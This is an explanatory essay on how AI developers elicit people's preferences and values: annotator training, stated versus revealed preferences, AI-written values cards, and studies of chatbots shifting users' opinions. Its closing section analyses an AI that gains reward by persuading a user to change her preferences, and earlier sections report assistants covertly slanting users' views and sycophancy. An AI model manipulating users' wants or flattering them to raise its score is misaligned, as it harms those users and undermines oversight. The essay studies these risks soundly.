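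In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that something like this is normal. Developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behavior, then filter out or merge their disagreements, so the model learns "a highly constrained normative stance". They compare RLHF to survey research that falls short of the field's usual standards, and to content moderation, in which a company decides what to allow. Booth also worked on the van experiments. The two positions are compatible if developers who influence their annotators say so.

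Coyne quotes the team that applied RLHF to GPT-3 as writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". That team wrote the instructions, answered annotators' questions about difficult cases, and preferred applicants who agreed with its judgments at least 75% of the time. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, though they too discussed hard cases with them.

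Coyne argues that whether to train annotators depends on why the developer is asking them. If annotators are standing in for the developer, as they might when choosing a chatbot's tone, it makes sense to train them to answer as the developer would. If the question is whether a drug dose is correct, the developer should find people who know about drugs. But if the aim is to find out what a community considers offensive, or to give the public a say in how a chatbot handles political disputes, training people to agree with the developer defeats the purpose. Coyne therefore recommends collecting these kinds of judgment separately, with different annotators and instructions.

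This seems better than being for or against training in general, but helpfulness belongs to more than one of these groups. The accuracy of a reply to Marta is a matter of fact, and its tone is arguably for the company to decide. The public might reasonably want a say in whether a chatbot should comfort frightened people or challenge them. A single question about which reply is more helpful covers all three.

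Which rule people are trained to use also matters. Those trained to use regret mostly agreed with the rule, and the control group already tended to choose that way, so the training may largely have helped them do what they were trying to do. Those trained to use partial return learned a rule that suits the algorithm but that many of them only partly accepted. This difference wouldn't show up in agreement figures alone, because the two groups followed their rules equally often in the original game.

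Developers could find out whether their instructions change annotators' choices by comparing trained annotators with a random group who get only the plain question, and by asking the trained group how often they agree with the instructions. If the trained group chose differently and said they disagreed with the instructions, the developers would know that the instructions caused the difference and could say so when describing what the model had learned.

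## Telling an AI what you want or letting it watch you choose

Instructions and wording can steer people's answers, so a developer might prefer to watch what people choose instead of asking them. This seems to avoid the problem because nobody has to find the right words. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that a well-aligned AI "will watch all of us" to learn what we really want. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed" and those people put into words "stated".

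### Letting an AI pick your lottery

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods with 267 American adults. Participants made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. They then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them, and could look back at their own choices as they wrote. After that, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. Their bonus could depend on a choice of their own or on one the AI made for them, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

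The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, different information about each person and had it predict the person's 13 new choices.

| What the model knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two earlier choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 earlier choices | 73% |
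| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The model got 65% of the questions right with no information about the person. Written instructions added six percentage points and choices added nine. The three-point gap is less than half a question out of 13, but it is half as large as the whole gain from instructions. Two choices from harder pairs of lotteries were enough to match the written instructions. Easy pairs helped the model less, probably because most people choose the same way when one lottery is plainly better.

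The AI-written instructions did nearly as well as the choices, so words can convey most of the information in the choices. Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. Some people may also have made less effort, since people's instructions averaged 239 characters and the AI's averaged 1,546. However, the instructions GPT-5.4 wrote from the same choices were no better than people's own.

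Instructions fell furthest short of choices among people who broke a standard rule of economics. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed 10 dollars to an 80% chance of 15 dollars. If we divide both chances by four, the options become a 25% chance of 10 dollars and a 20% chance of 15 dollars. Under expected utility theory, the person should still prefer the 10-dollar option, but many people switch to the 15-dollar one. The economist Maurice Allais described patterns like this in 1953.

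The first 13 choices gave each person four opportunities to show such a pattern. For people who never did, instructions and choices worked about equally well. Each pattern a person showed was associated with a 4.1-point drop in the accuracy of predictions from instructions, but only a 2.6-point drop for predictions from choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show these patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Someone who especially values certainty has to explain that as well as how much risk they like, whereas their choices already reflect both.

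Choices gave more accurate predictions for 46% of participants, instructions did for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants also had to pick which of the two the AI would use on their behalf. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance. Most people picked the method they expected to work at least as well as the other, so the problem was that they misjudged which would work better.

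The comparison favors choices in one way, because it measures how well each method predicts more choices of the same kind. It may favor instructions in another, because people wrote them just after choosing, and someone writing from scratch might do worse. Writing the instructions could also have changed the later choices, much as giving reasons changed which posters people took home. Ellis and Huang tried to limit this by not telling people that their later choices would be used to measure the AI's accuracy. But everyone wrote instructions, so there is no comparison group that chose without writing any.

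### Asking for facts and rewarding length

AI answers differ in many more ways than lotteries, which differ only in their prizes and chances. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI answers with how they rated actual answers. The participants came from PRISM, the dataset in which one person scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. Before talking to any AI model, they had rated how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them. Helpfulness, factuality and good writing averaged between 87 and 90 out of 100, and reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54.

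The survey hadn't asked about length, but of the text features the researchers measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, one that was longer by a standard deviation scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, other things being equal. Answers with lists or headings also tended to score higher, and refusals tended to score lower. The models in PRISM had been told to stay under 50 words, so a participant could favor the longer of two answers and still want a short one.

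At first, people's stated priorities seemed almost unrelated to their ratings. People who said a quality mattered more to them didn't, on average, give more credit to answers that scored higher on the researchers' text measure of it. But some of those measures were crude. For factuality, the software counted numbers and capitalized words, and that count had almost no relation to whether participants found an answer factual and informative.

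Chen and colleagues then used other participants' opinions to measure how strong each model was in each quality. People who cared relatively more about a quality did give higher ratings to models that others thought were strong in it. The effect was small, at roughly one rating point for a difference of one standard deviation in both the priority and others' opinion of the model, but it disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality. So part of the apparent gap between words and ratings came from how the researchers had translated the words.

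What people wrote after their conversations was a guide to how much weight they gave length in their ratings, while their rankings of the seven qualities had no detectable relationship to it. About 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones, though the software used to find these requests missed most of them. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, even when the researchers counted only earlier conversations. Someone who asks for a shorter answer is naming the feature they are reacting to, which a high score for "helpful" doesn't do.

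Information about a particular person did little to help predict which answers they would prefer. A model trained on everyone's ratings put two answers in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding a person's priorities brought no detectable improvement. Adding their written comments raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in every 770, and adding information from their past ratings raised it by no more than that. Using a better model of people in general raised accuracy by 1.11 points. Each person had only about six conversations, on varied subjects, so there was little to learn from, and watching people choose had no clear advantage over asking them what they wanted.

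### Blunt criticism, please

Suppose Owen asks a chatbot for help with his slides. In its settings he writes, "Be blunt. Tell me what's wrong." Over the next few months, the chatbot shows him 100 pairs of replies, each with one reply that criticizes his work and one that praises it. He picks the praise 70 times. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these choices imply a reward about 0.85 higher for praise than for criticism, even though he asked for criticism.

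Perhaps Owen had a settled preference for hearing about faults from someone on his side, and "blunt" was the wrong word for it. The critical replies were harsh, and many of the kind ones also mentioned something he could fix. If that was his preference, his ratings are a better guide than his description, and he would probably agree if someone showed him a better description.

People can describe their preferences badly. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to choose, 15 times each, which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but their choices depended mostly on how much effort the email would take to write. Predictions based on their ranking were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on their choices. The mistake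 may be smaller than it sounds, because people ranked effort almost as high as urgency. They also tended to want help with urgent routine emails but not with urgent unfamiliar ones, so urgency could have affected their choices in opposite directions and shown no effect on average.

Owen may instead have formed two preferences in two ways. When he filled in the settings, he was thinking about a talk that went badly last year. When he compares replies late at night, he notices how each one makes him feel. The gamblers who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other did something similar. On this account, neither his sentence nor his ratings are a faulty version of the other, and how the chatbot should respond depends on which situation he is in.

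The third possibility is that Owen wants criticism and can say why, but gives in to praise when he gets it. In Moran's terms, his sentence is an avowal of an ideal he fails to live up to. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this behavior to that of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl may be giving the guest more of something the guest wants to stop eating. If Owen is like the guest, the chatbot should keep criticizing him despite his ratings.

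*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with news articles. One group was recommended articles that an algorithm predicted they would actually want to read, and another was recommended articles it predicted they would ideally want to read. Among the 2,504 people in these groups whose two recommendations would have differed, more people read the "actual" recommendation (52% against 40%), and people enjoyed it more. But those who got the "ideal" one said they felt better off and would pay more for the service. They answered within minutes, and their answers may partly reflect what they think they ought to value.

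### Why more watching may not settle it

All three accounts of Owen fit the same sentence and the same 70 choices, though they call for different replies. More choices of the same kind wouldn't help either. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general version of this point. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behavior, mistakes included. The person's behavior is then *p*(*R*). Now imagine an opposite planner, −*p*, that treats every want the way *p* would treat its reverse. It follows that

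$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

Someone who wants praise and is fairly good at getting it behaves exactly like someone who wants criticism but whose mistakes lead them to the same choices. Watching them in new situations can't tell them apart, because they would act the same way in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, since the two are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs some assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which it can't get from behavior alone.

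Few people would dispute the assumption that no one reliably does the opposite of what he wants, and it rules out the strangest explanations. But it doesn't rule out any of the three accounts of Owen, because people do choose the wrong word, want different things at different times, and give in to temptation.

The chatbot could still find evidence for one account by offering Owen a reply that lists the faults kindly. If he nearly always chose it over both praise and harsh criticism, poor translation would be the best explanation. If he still chose pure praise, the chatbot could ask whether he wants it to ignore his ratings. A "yes" would suggest that he has an ideal he isn't living up to, but only if the chatbot gives more weight to what he says at that moment than to what he chooses later, and whether to do so is the question it was trying to settle.

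Studies of real users leave the same uncertainty. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, note that when people in an international survey said what values they wanted from AI, they mentioned truthfulness most. They then asked 200 other people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and in separate tests it stuck to correct answers under pressure 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. Users found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether users disliked being contradicted or the way the chatbot did it.

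Many people choose flattery when they can. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. But there seems to be a limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants slightly disliked a chatbot that was more flattering than the ordinary version. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that in three collections of human judgments, preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average, often when the user was right. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a user who asks for criticism secretly wants praise.

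### Do choices deserve the last word?

Choices reveal what people want only in combination with what they believe. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado. An observer who recorded a preference for wasabi would predict Sam's next meal badly. Beck uses the example to argue against the strongest version of revealed preference theory, which holds that preferences in economics are just patterns in what people choose. On that view, some economists would say that Owen prefers praise, that his sentence doesn't count, and that there is no gap to explain. But Owen may have chosen praise because he believed it, and he might choose differently if he learned that the chatbot praises everyone's slides.

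Choices also depend on the options and how they are presented, as the bets showed, so watching people choose is another form of elicitation. Whoever is watching also has to decide which behavior counts as a choice. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 PRISM participants return after two years and talk with four AI models side by side. People's ratings and the prices they said they would pay gave the same favorite 72% of the time. Measures such as which model people wrote to first, or how much they wrote to it, matched their explicit judgments only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A system that learned from attention would often have picked a different favorite from one that learned from ratings.

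The best reply is that choices at least predict later choices, which is useful whatever a preference really is. The lottery experiment supports this, and so does *PRISM-X*, where people preferred models trained on PRISM ratings to the original model. A model given a description of the person did worse than the original, mostly because its answers were shorter. But training on the ratings also made the models more sycophantic. And although the wishes participants had written two years earlier weren't the best guide to which answer they would pick, 92% agreed that those wishes still reflected what they wanted from AI.

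Whether prediction is enough depends on what one wants to predict. In *Peering Through Preferences*, researchers trained one system on comparisons between answers and another on scores for single answers. Each system did better when people judged it by the method used to train it. When people compared answers, the first system's lead over an untrained one was about twice as large as the second's (11.2 points against 5.3). When people gave scores, the second did slightly better (5 against 4). For a lottery, a person's next choice is a reasonable standard, because there is little else to get right. But Owen also has to face an audience, and if his slides are bad, correctly predicting that he would enjoy hearing they were good doesn't help him much.

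When a person's words and choices conflict, an AI system that has both must give one of them more weight. In the lottery experiment, the written instructions and the earlier choices led to different predictions about a quarter of the time. When Ellis and Huang gave the models both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang suspect the two companies' training methods explain the difference. If this difference extends beyond lotteries, Owen could give two chatbots the same instruction and the same ratings and get more criticism from one than the other.

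## An AI that writes down your values

Owen supplied both the words and the choices that conflicted. A chatbot can instead supply the words and ask the person only whether they fit. Suppose Marta talks to one about the job offer for twenty minutes, and it writes, "You value being there for people who depend on you." She reads this and says, "Yes, that's exactly it."

Her agreement might be recognition, if she valued this all along and the sentence describes it better than she had. It might be persuasion, if the sentence is wrong about her but put well enough that she believes it, while she goes on choosing as she always has. Or it might be adoption, if the sentence wasn't true when she read it but becomes true because accepting it leads her to give her father and sister more weight.

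Marta would say yes in all three cases and might feel equally sure each time. But a chatbot that then acted on the value it had written down would be serving values she already had in the case of recognition, values she doesn't have in the case of persuasion, and values it had given her in the case of adoption.

### From an answer to a card

For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a GPT-4 chatbot interview 500 Americans, whom they recruited to match the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of three awkward questions a user might ask ChatGPT and said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. One question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one came from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and one was about the weapons the January 6 rioters used.

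Many people start with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot then asks what good thing the rule protects, when the person last lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. It keeps returning to what the person pays attention to when choosing. The researchers are looking only for what matters to the person for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the check for intimacy shows what she values.

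GPT-4 uses these answers to write a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. For example, a card called "Igniting Curiosity" lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. People can ask for changes until they are satisfied, and 97% of participants got a card.

The researchers took from Taylor the idea that a value is a standard for judging options, not just another thing a person wants. They also agree with him that someone who replaces one value with another may have learned something. But Taylor held that putting a desire into words can change it, while they mostly write as if the interview brings out values people already had.

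### Whose words are on the card?

People whose first answer was a slogan felt as well represented by their card as anyone else. The paper prints one such interview in full and presents it as a success. The participant began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. When questioned further, she recalled how scared she had been when she once thought she was pregnant, and said that she now thinks about how others would feel. The chatbot then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card mentions feelings of loyalty and blessing that she hadn't brought up, and leaves out what she said about other people's feelings.

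She approved of the card for Christians, but said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was about her personal values and wouldn't guide its conversations with everyone, but she still said no. When it asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value and left the card unchanged.

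She finally said yes because the chatbot had narrowed the question, not because she recognized her values in the card as written or had been persuaded of it. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, since the study was meant to combine people's cards into a guide for how a model should treat users in general. One transcript can't show how often this happened, but it shows that a record of approval can hide a clear objection.

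Many participants also approved of cards that the chatbot had first written for someone else. After each interview, the software looked for an existing card with the same meaning and, if it found one, showed the person that card instead of a new one. The interviews produced only 85 distinct cards, so if nearly everyone had one card, about 400 people had a card first written for someone else. When the team checked, 95% said the shared card represented them well.

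This may mean that people have many values in common, or a well-written card might appeal to almost anyone. Participants also looked through a mixture of cards and selected the ones they thought wise for the question they had picked. They selected cards from interviews about a different question about as often (38.3% of the time) as cards from interviews about their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply widely, but we would expect the same result if people were responding mainly to sensible, attractive wording. Participants did turn down most of the cards, though, so they weren't approving of everything.

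### Which value is wiser?

The team asked people which of two values was wiser in a given context, because a vote for the best card would have favored whatever was already popular. The team counted a value as wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other one, because it either captures what was important about the other or balances that against something else.

To collect these judgments, the team had GPT-4 write short stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another. In one story, someone who wanted to instill discipline realizes that the real aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better way to reach it. Participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a moral graph, has 85 cards and 100 arrows. They then ranked the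 cards with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by their links, so a card gains more from improving on a highly ranked card than on a low-ranked one.

On the abortion question, a card called "Informed Autonomy" rose toward the top as the researchers counted more people's votes. They see this as a sign that the method can find expertise, because the card was the most common one among people who said they had had or considered an abortion. But it came up in only about 13 of the 60 conversations with these people (22%).

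About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process. The team also showed people their own card between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% said their card's position was fair. An appendix cites this result as showing that people endorsed the wiser card over their own. That is a much stronger claim, because someone can think the ranking is fair and still prefer their own card.

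The stories are a weak point because the team designed them to make each change look like growth, so people might say yes more because of the story than the values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by having GPT-4 write each story in both directions. If readers also agreed that someone who moved from curiosity to discipline had become wiser, the arrows would be weak evidence about either value. When the paper came out, the team was training a model on a larger graph but didn't yet know whether people would prefer to use it.

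### A portrait from a month of chat

In an interview, people know that someone is asking about their values. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), an AI instead inferred them from ordinary conversation. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for several weeks with "Day", a chatbot instructed to act like a good friend. Its instructions didn't mention values. Each person sent it 159 messages on average. They also completed a standard 57-question survey about 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same survey on their behalf.

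Each participant compared a chart of their own survey answers with a chart of the AI's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen thought their own chart represented their values better, and five chose the AI's. If nobody could tell the charts apart, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so participants seem to have recognized their own answers to some extent.

That five people preferred the AI's chart doesn't show that it knew them better than they knew themselves. One realized she had misread some of the survey questions. Another said that Koreans tend to pick answers in the middle of the scale. In both cases, the problem may have been poor survey answers rather than a lack of self-knowledge. Overall, the AI came within one point of the person's own answer about 64% of the time, on a scale from 1 to 6. This is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing 4 every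 time would come within one point of any answer from 3 to 5.

An earlier part of the study gives better evidence of recognition. Participants wrote three questions they would use to vet a potential friend, and an AI used four methods to answer each question as if it were the participant. Participants rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing which method had produced it.

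| What the AI based its answer on | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.83 |
| The person's survey scores | 4.62 |
| Randomly chosen values | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person's values, as the AI saw them | 2.27 |

People clearly didn't just agree with whatever the AI wrote, and they rated the answers before reading any explanation that could have persuaded them. But the ratings covered style as well as values, and the answers based on a person's chats imitated how that person wrote. The answers based on random values scored slightly above the middle of the scale, partly because some were general enough to suit anyone.

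After comparing the charts, participants could read the AI's reasons for each survey answer, and some of them changed their minds. One man had rated his country's stability as a 5, meaning important, but the AI had given it a 2 because he had never mentioned it. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgment. That is likely, since not mentioning something to a chatbot is poor evidence of not valuing it. But he may have chosen 5 because it seemed the responsible answer, and then recognized that the AI was right. Observing a later choice might have helped to settle this, but the study didn't include one.

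Other participants were not persuaded. One laughed when the AI cited his cheap kebab lunch as a sign that he didn't care about wealth. A shy woman rejected its conclusion that she dreaded being shamed. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) adds that several people noticed at the time that the explanations were swaying them.

### Correcting the description

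If a description might be wrong, it seems sensible to let people edit it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. The researchers first had language models find ten ways the options differed, such as a film's emotional depth or the intensity of its action. Each participant then made 20 choices.

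After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what that choice suggested they liked, and could keep or remove each one. Others could regrade each statement on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The researchers then built two models of each person, one from the choices alone and one that also used the corrections. They compared how well the models predicted the person's choices and asked the person which model's profile they preferred.

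| Choices | Type of correction | Change in accuracy from using corrections (percentage points) | Preference for the corrected profile (0 = neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Moral dilemmas | Regrade | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films | Regrade | +2.6 | +1.37 |

People in all four groups preferred the corrected profile. But the corrections made by the group that kept or removed statements about films didn't improve the predictions, and that group liked its corrected profile more than either group that judged dilemmas did. So people's approval of a profile was a poor guide to how well it predicted them.

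This comparison isn't exact, because the researchers chose new settings for the models before measuring accuracy, so people saw slightly different profiles from the ones tested for accuracy. People can also have innocent reasons to prefer a profile that predicts no better. It might describe the films they would ideally watch, or someone who has just approved the statement that she loves emotional films might be glad to see it again.

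Where the corrections did improve accuracy, part of the reason could be that people adopted what they had approved. After approving that statement, a person might pick a more emotional film next time, and the statement would then predict a choice it had helped to cause. A third group was given the same choices but saw no statements, so Wojtowicz and colleagues could check whether seeing the statements changed which films people chose.

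### Six minutes later

A portrait could also be accurate when a person approves it but soon go out of date. *Deflecting the Value Compass* found that a brief conversation with a language model moved people's priorities toward personal interests.

In that experiment, 200 American adults wrote advice for three people with dilemmas. One dilemma resembled Marta's, with a better job in another city and a partner who liked the city they lived in. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed text in which an AI set out the considerations. After each dilemma, everyone answered a different set of 19 questions about their own values. The researchers measured how much higher people rated personal values, such as achievement and independence, than social ones, such as tradition and concern for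 others.

Compared with people who had only read the text, those who had talked with a model moved 0.31 to 0.43 points toward personal values on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). After the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the difference was no longer detectable. The third round took only about six minutes.

People's values did not necessarily bounce back, however. About a third of the narrowing occurred because the people who had read the text also drifted toward personal values. The third dilemma was also new, so the changed priorities may have persisted only for the dilemma people had discussed. In that case, the researchers would have found them by returning to it. This possibility matters for Marta because she would face the same decision the next day.

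It is also unclear whether the models' words caused the shift. People who talked with a model spent nearly four minutes longer on the second round, so they may have moved because they had thought more. How much people liked or trusted the model didn't predict how far they moved, so asking Marta what she thought of the chatbot wouldn't reveal whether it had influenced her.

The paper recommends measuring people's values before a conversation or some time after it. This is a problem for value interviews, where people approve their card at the end of a conversation about what matters to them. If the conversation briefly changed their priorities, the card might still record the change long after their priorities had changed back.

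### An assistant with an opinion

A writing assistant can supply words less noticeably by finishing people's sentences. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to some participants that social media is good for society, and to others that it is bad.

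People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote alone. Some were probably saving effort, since the fastest writers moved furthest toward its side. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, and even those who spent four to six minutes writing leaned toward its view.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect was about a fifth of a standard deviation, whether the assistant argued for or against social media. Few people noticed the slant. Even when the assistant argued against their opinion, only 30% said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable.

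Jakesch and colleagues doubt that the assistant's arguments gradually convinced people, because its influence was already visible in the first sentence they wrote and didn't grow. But the survey measured people's attitudes only once, so their attitudes could have changed gradually even if their writing didn't. Alternatively, people may have read their own post and inferred that they held the view it expressed, much as people may infer a taste from a choice they believe they made.

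The experiment can't separate the effect of writing from that of reading the suggestions, because the comparison group saw no suggestions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* summarizes a later experiment in which an interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did as plain text. Warning people about the bias didn't protect them. The paper also describes a study in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. The influence of a conversation can therefore last much longer than six minutes, at least when the chatbot has been told to persuade.

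These experiments show that a system can change people's views of social media or a moral question by supplying words. None of the participants read a description of themselves, so the experiments don't show that people take on values by accepting such a description.

### A test with false portraits

Researchers could separate recognition, persuasion and adoption by giving some people a portrait that the researchers know is false. They would first measure everyone's values twice, a few weeks apart, to see which ones were stable. They would then randomly assign each person to get an accurate portrait, a portrait with an important value reversed, or no portrait. Both kinds of portrait would come with equally fluent explanations, and people would say whether they agreed with the portrait they got.

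A month later, everyone would make a real choice that seemed unrelated to the study. For example, if the false portraits had described cautious people as adventurous, the choice could be between a surprise day trip and a shopping voucher of the same value.

| If agreement is mostly | People with a false portrait would | A month later, they would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Reject it | Like people with no portrait |
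| Persuasion | Often accept it | Like people with no portrait |
| Adoption | Often accept it | More like the portrait |

Suppose 40% of the people with no portrait choose the trip, compared with 52% of those whom the false portrait called adventurous. The portrait has then raised the share choosing the trip by 12 percentage points. If 60% of the second group accepted the portrait and the rest were unaffected, the effect on those who accepted it was 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20 percentage points. Comparing people who accepted the portrait with people who rejected it would be misleading, because more adventurous people would be more likely to accept it. The 20-point estimate would be wrong if the portrait annoyed some people into choosing the voucher.

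The researchers would need about 270 people in each group to detect a 12-point difference reliably. The experiments that altered people's political answers are fairly close to this design, but they measured later ratings, not choices with something at stake.

Comparing people with stable and unstable values would also be useful. If someone ranked adventure first in one survey and fifth in the next, a portrait that calls her adventurous isn't clearly false. In Taylor's best case, putting a feeling into words settles it when it could have developed in more than one way, so we would expect people like her to adopt the portrait most readily. If people with stable values adopted false portraits just as often, the portraits would be changing values that were already definite, and Taylor's account would explain little of the effect.

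### Believing the portrait

Even clear evidence that Marta had adopted a new value wouldn't show that the description was part of it. By Moran's argument about belief, a card can't be part of her value until she believes it, and she could click "yes" just to finish the interview.

Belief may not be enough either, because there are two ways Marta could come to believe the sentence about people who depend on her. She might trust it because the chatbot has read hundreds of her messages, which would make her belief an attribution, like the psychoanalytic patient's belief that she felt betrayed. Or she might think about her father's appointments and her sister's workload and conclude that these matter more than the pay. That would be an avowal, and the chatbot's sentence would only have prompted her thinking.

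The man who changed his mind about national stability seems to have made an attribution, because he considered how often he thought about the subject rather than whether a stable country was worth caring about. Asking people "Does this sound like you?" encourages them to look for evidence about themselves, while asking "Is this what should matter here?" encourages them to decide. The value interviews include both kinds of question, about people's past choices and about what ChatGPT should consider, so a card can mix what a person has valued with what she has just concluded.

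Yun and colleagues suggest that AI systems should ask people for their own view first, show the messages behind each inference, and give reasons for and against it. This should help against persuasion, because people could see when the evidence was weak. It would do less to prevent adoption, since someone can examine a description carefully and then decide to live by it.

That isn't necessarily bad. If Marta thinks about the sentence for a week and decides that her family should count for more, it hardly matters whether a chatbot or her friend suggested it. But her friend found words for one person, whereas the 500 interviews produced 85 cards. If the model that writes the cards is biased toward certain values, it could nudge many people toward those values, and each person might still feel that the card described them perfectly.

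## A learner that can change the wants it serves

A biased model might push people toward certain values by accident, but a system that learns from people's approval could learn to do so because it raises the system's score. If someone's wants are hard to satisfy and easy to influence, the system may earn more approval by changing those wants than by serving them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a system's actions change its surroundings and a fixed rule scores the results. The paper adds a person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers everything that affects how the person would judge the system's behavior, including beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own scoring rule, *R*<sub>θ</sub>, and the system's actions can change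 the person's state as well as the surroundings.

In this model, a person can score the same action differently at different times. For example, Alice asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The model doesn't determine which request the assistant should follow. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no way of behaving is best by every scoring rule the person could come to have.

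### Talking Ines out of trains

Suppose Ines, who has preferred trains for twenty years, gets an AI travel assistant. The train to her next conference is slow, so she would give the trip 5 points, where 0 means she would be equally happy staying home. The assistant could book the train. Or it could spend a week telling her how pleasant flying has become until she agrees, then book a flight, which is easier for it to book correctly. These invented scores show how she would judge each part with her old taste and with her new one.

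| | Old taste | New taste |
|---|---|---|
| The week of persuasion | −1 | 0 |
| The train trip | 5 | 2 |
| The flight | −3 | 8 |

What the assistant learns to do depends on which taste its developers use to score it.

| Taste that counts | Book the train | Persuade her, then book the flight | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial taste | 5 | −1 − 3 = −4 | Train |
| Her final taste | 5 | 0 + 8 = 8 | Persuasion |
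| Her taste at each moment | 5 | −1 + 8 = 7 | Persuasion |

The train scores 5 in every row because Ines keeps her old taste if nobody talks her out of it. In symbols, the three totals are

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)$$

where *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, and θ<sub>0</sub>, θ<sub>*H*</sub> and θ<sub>*t*</sub> are her initial, final and current states.

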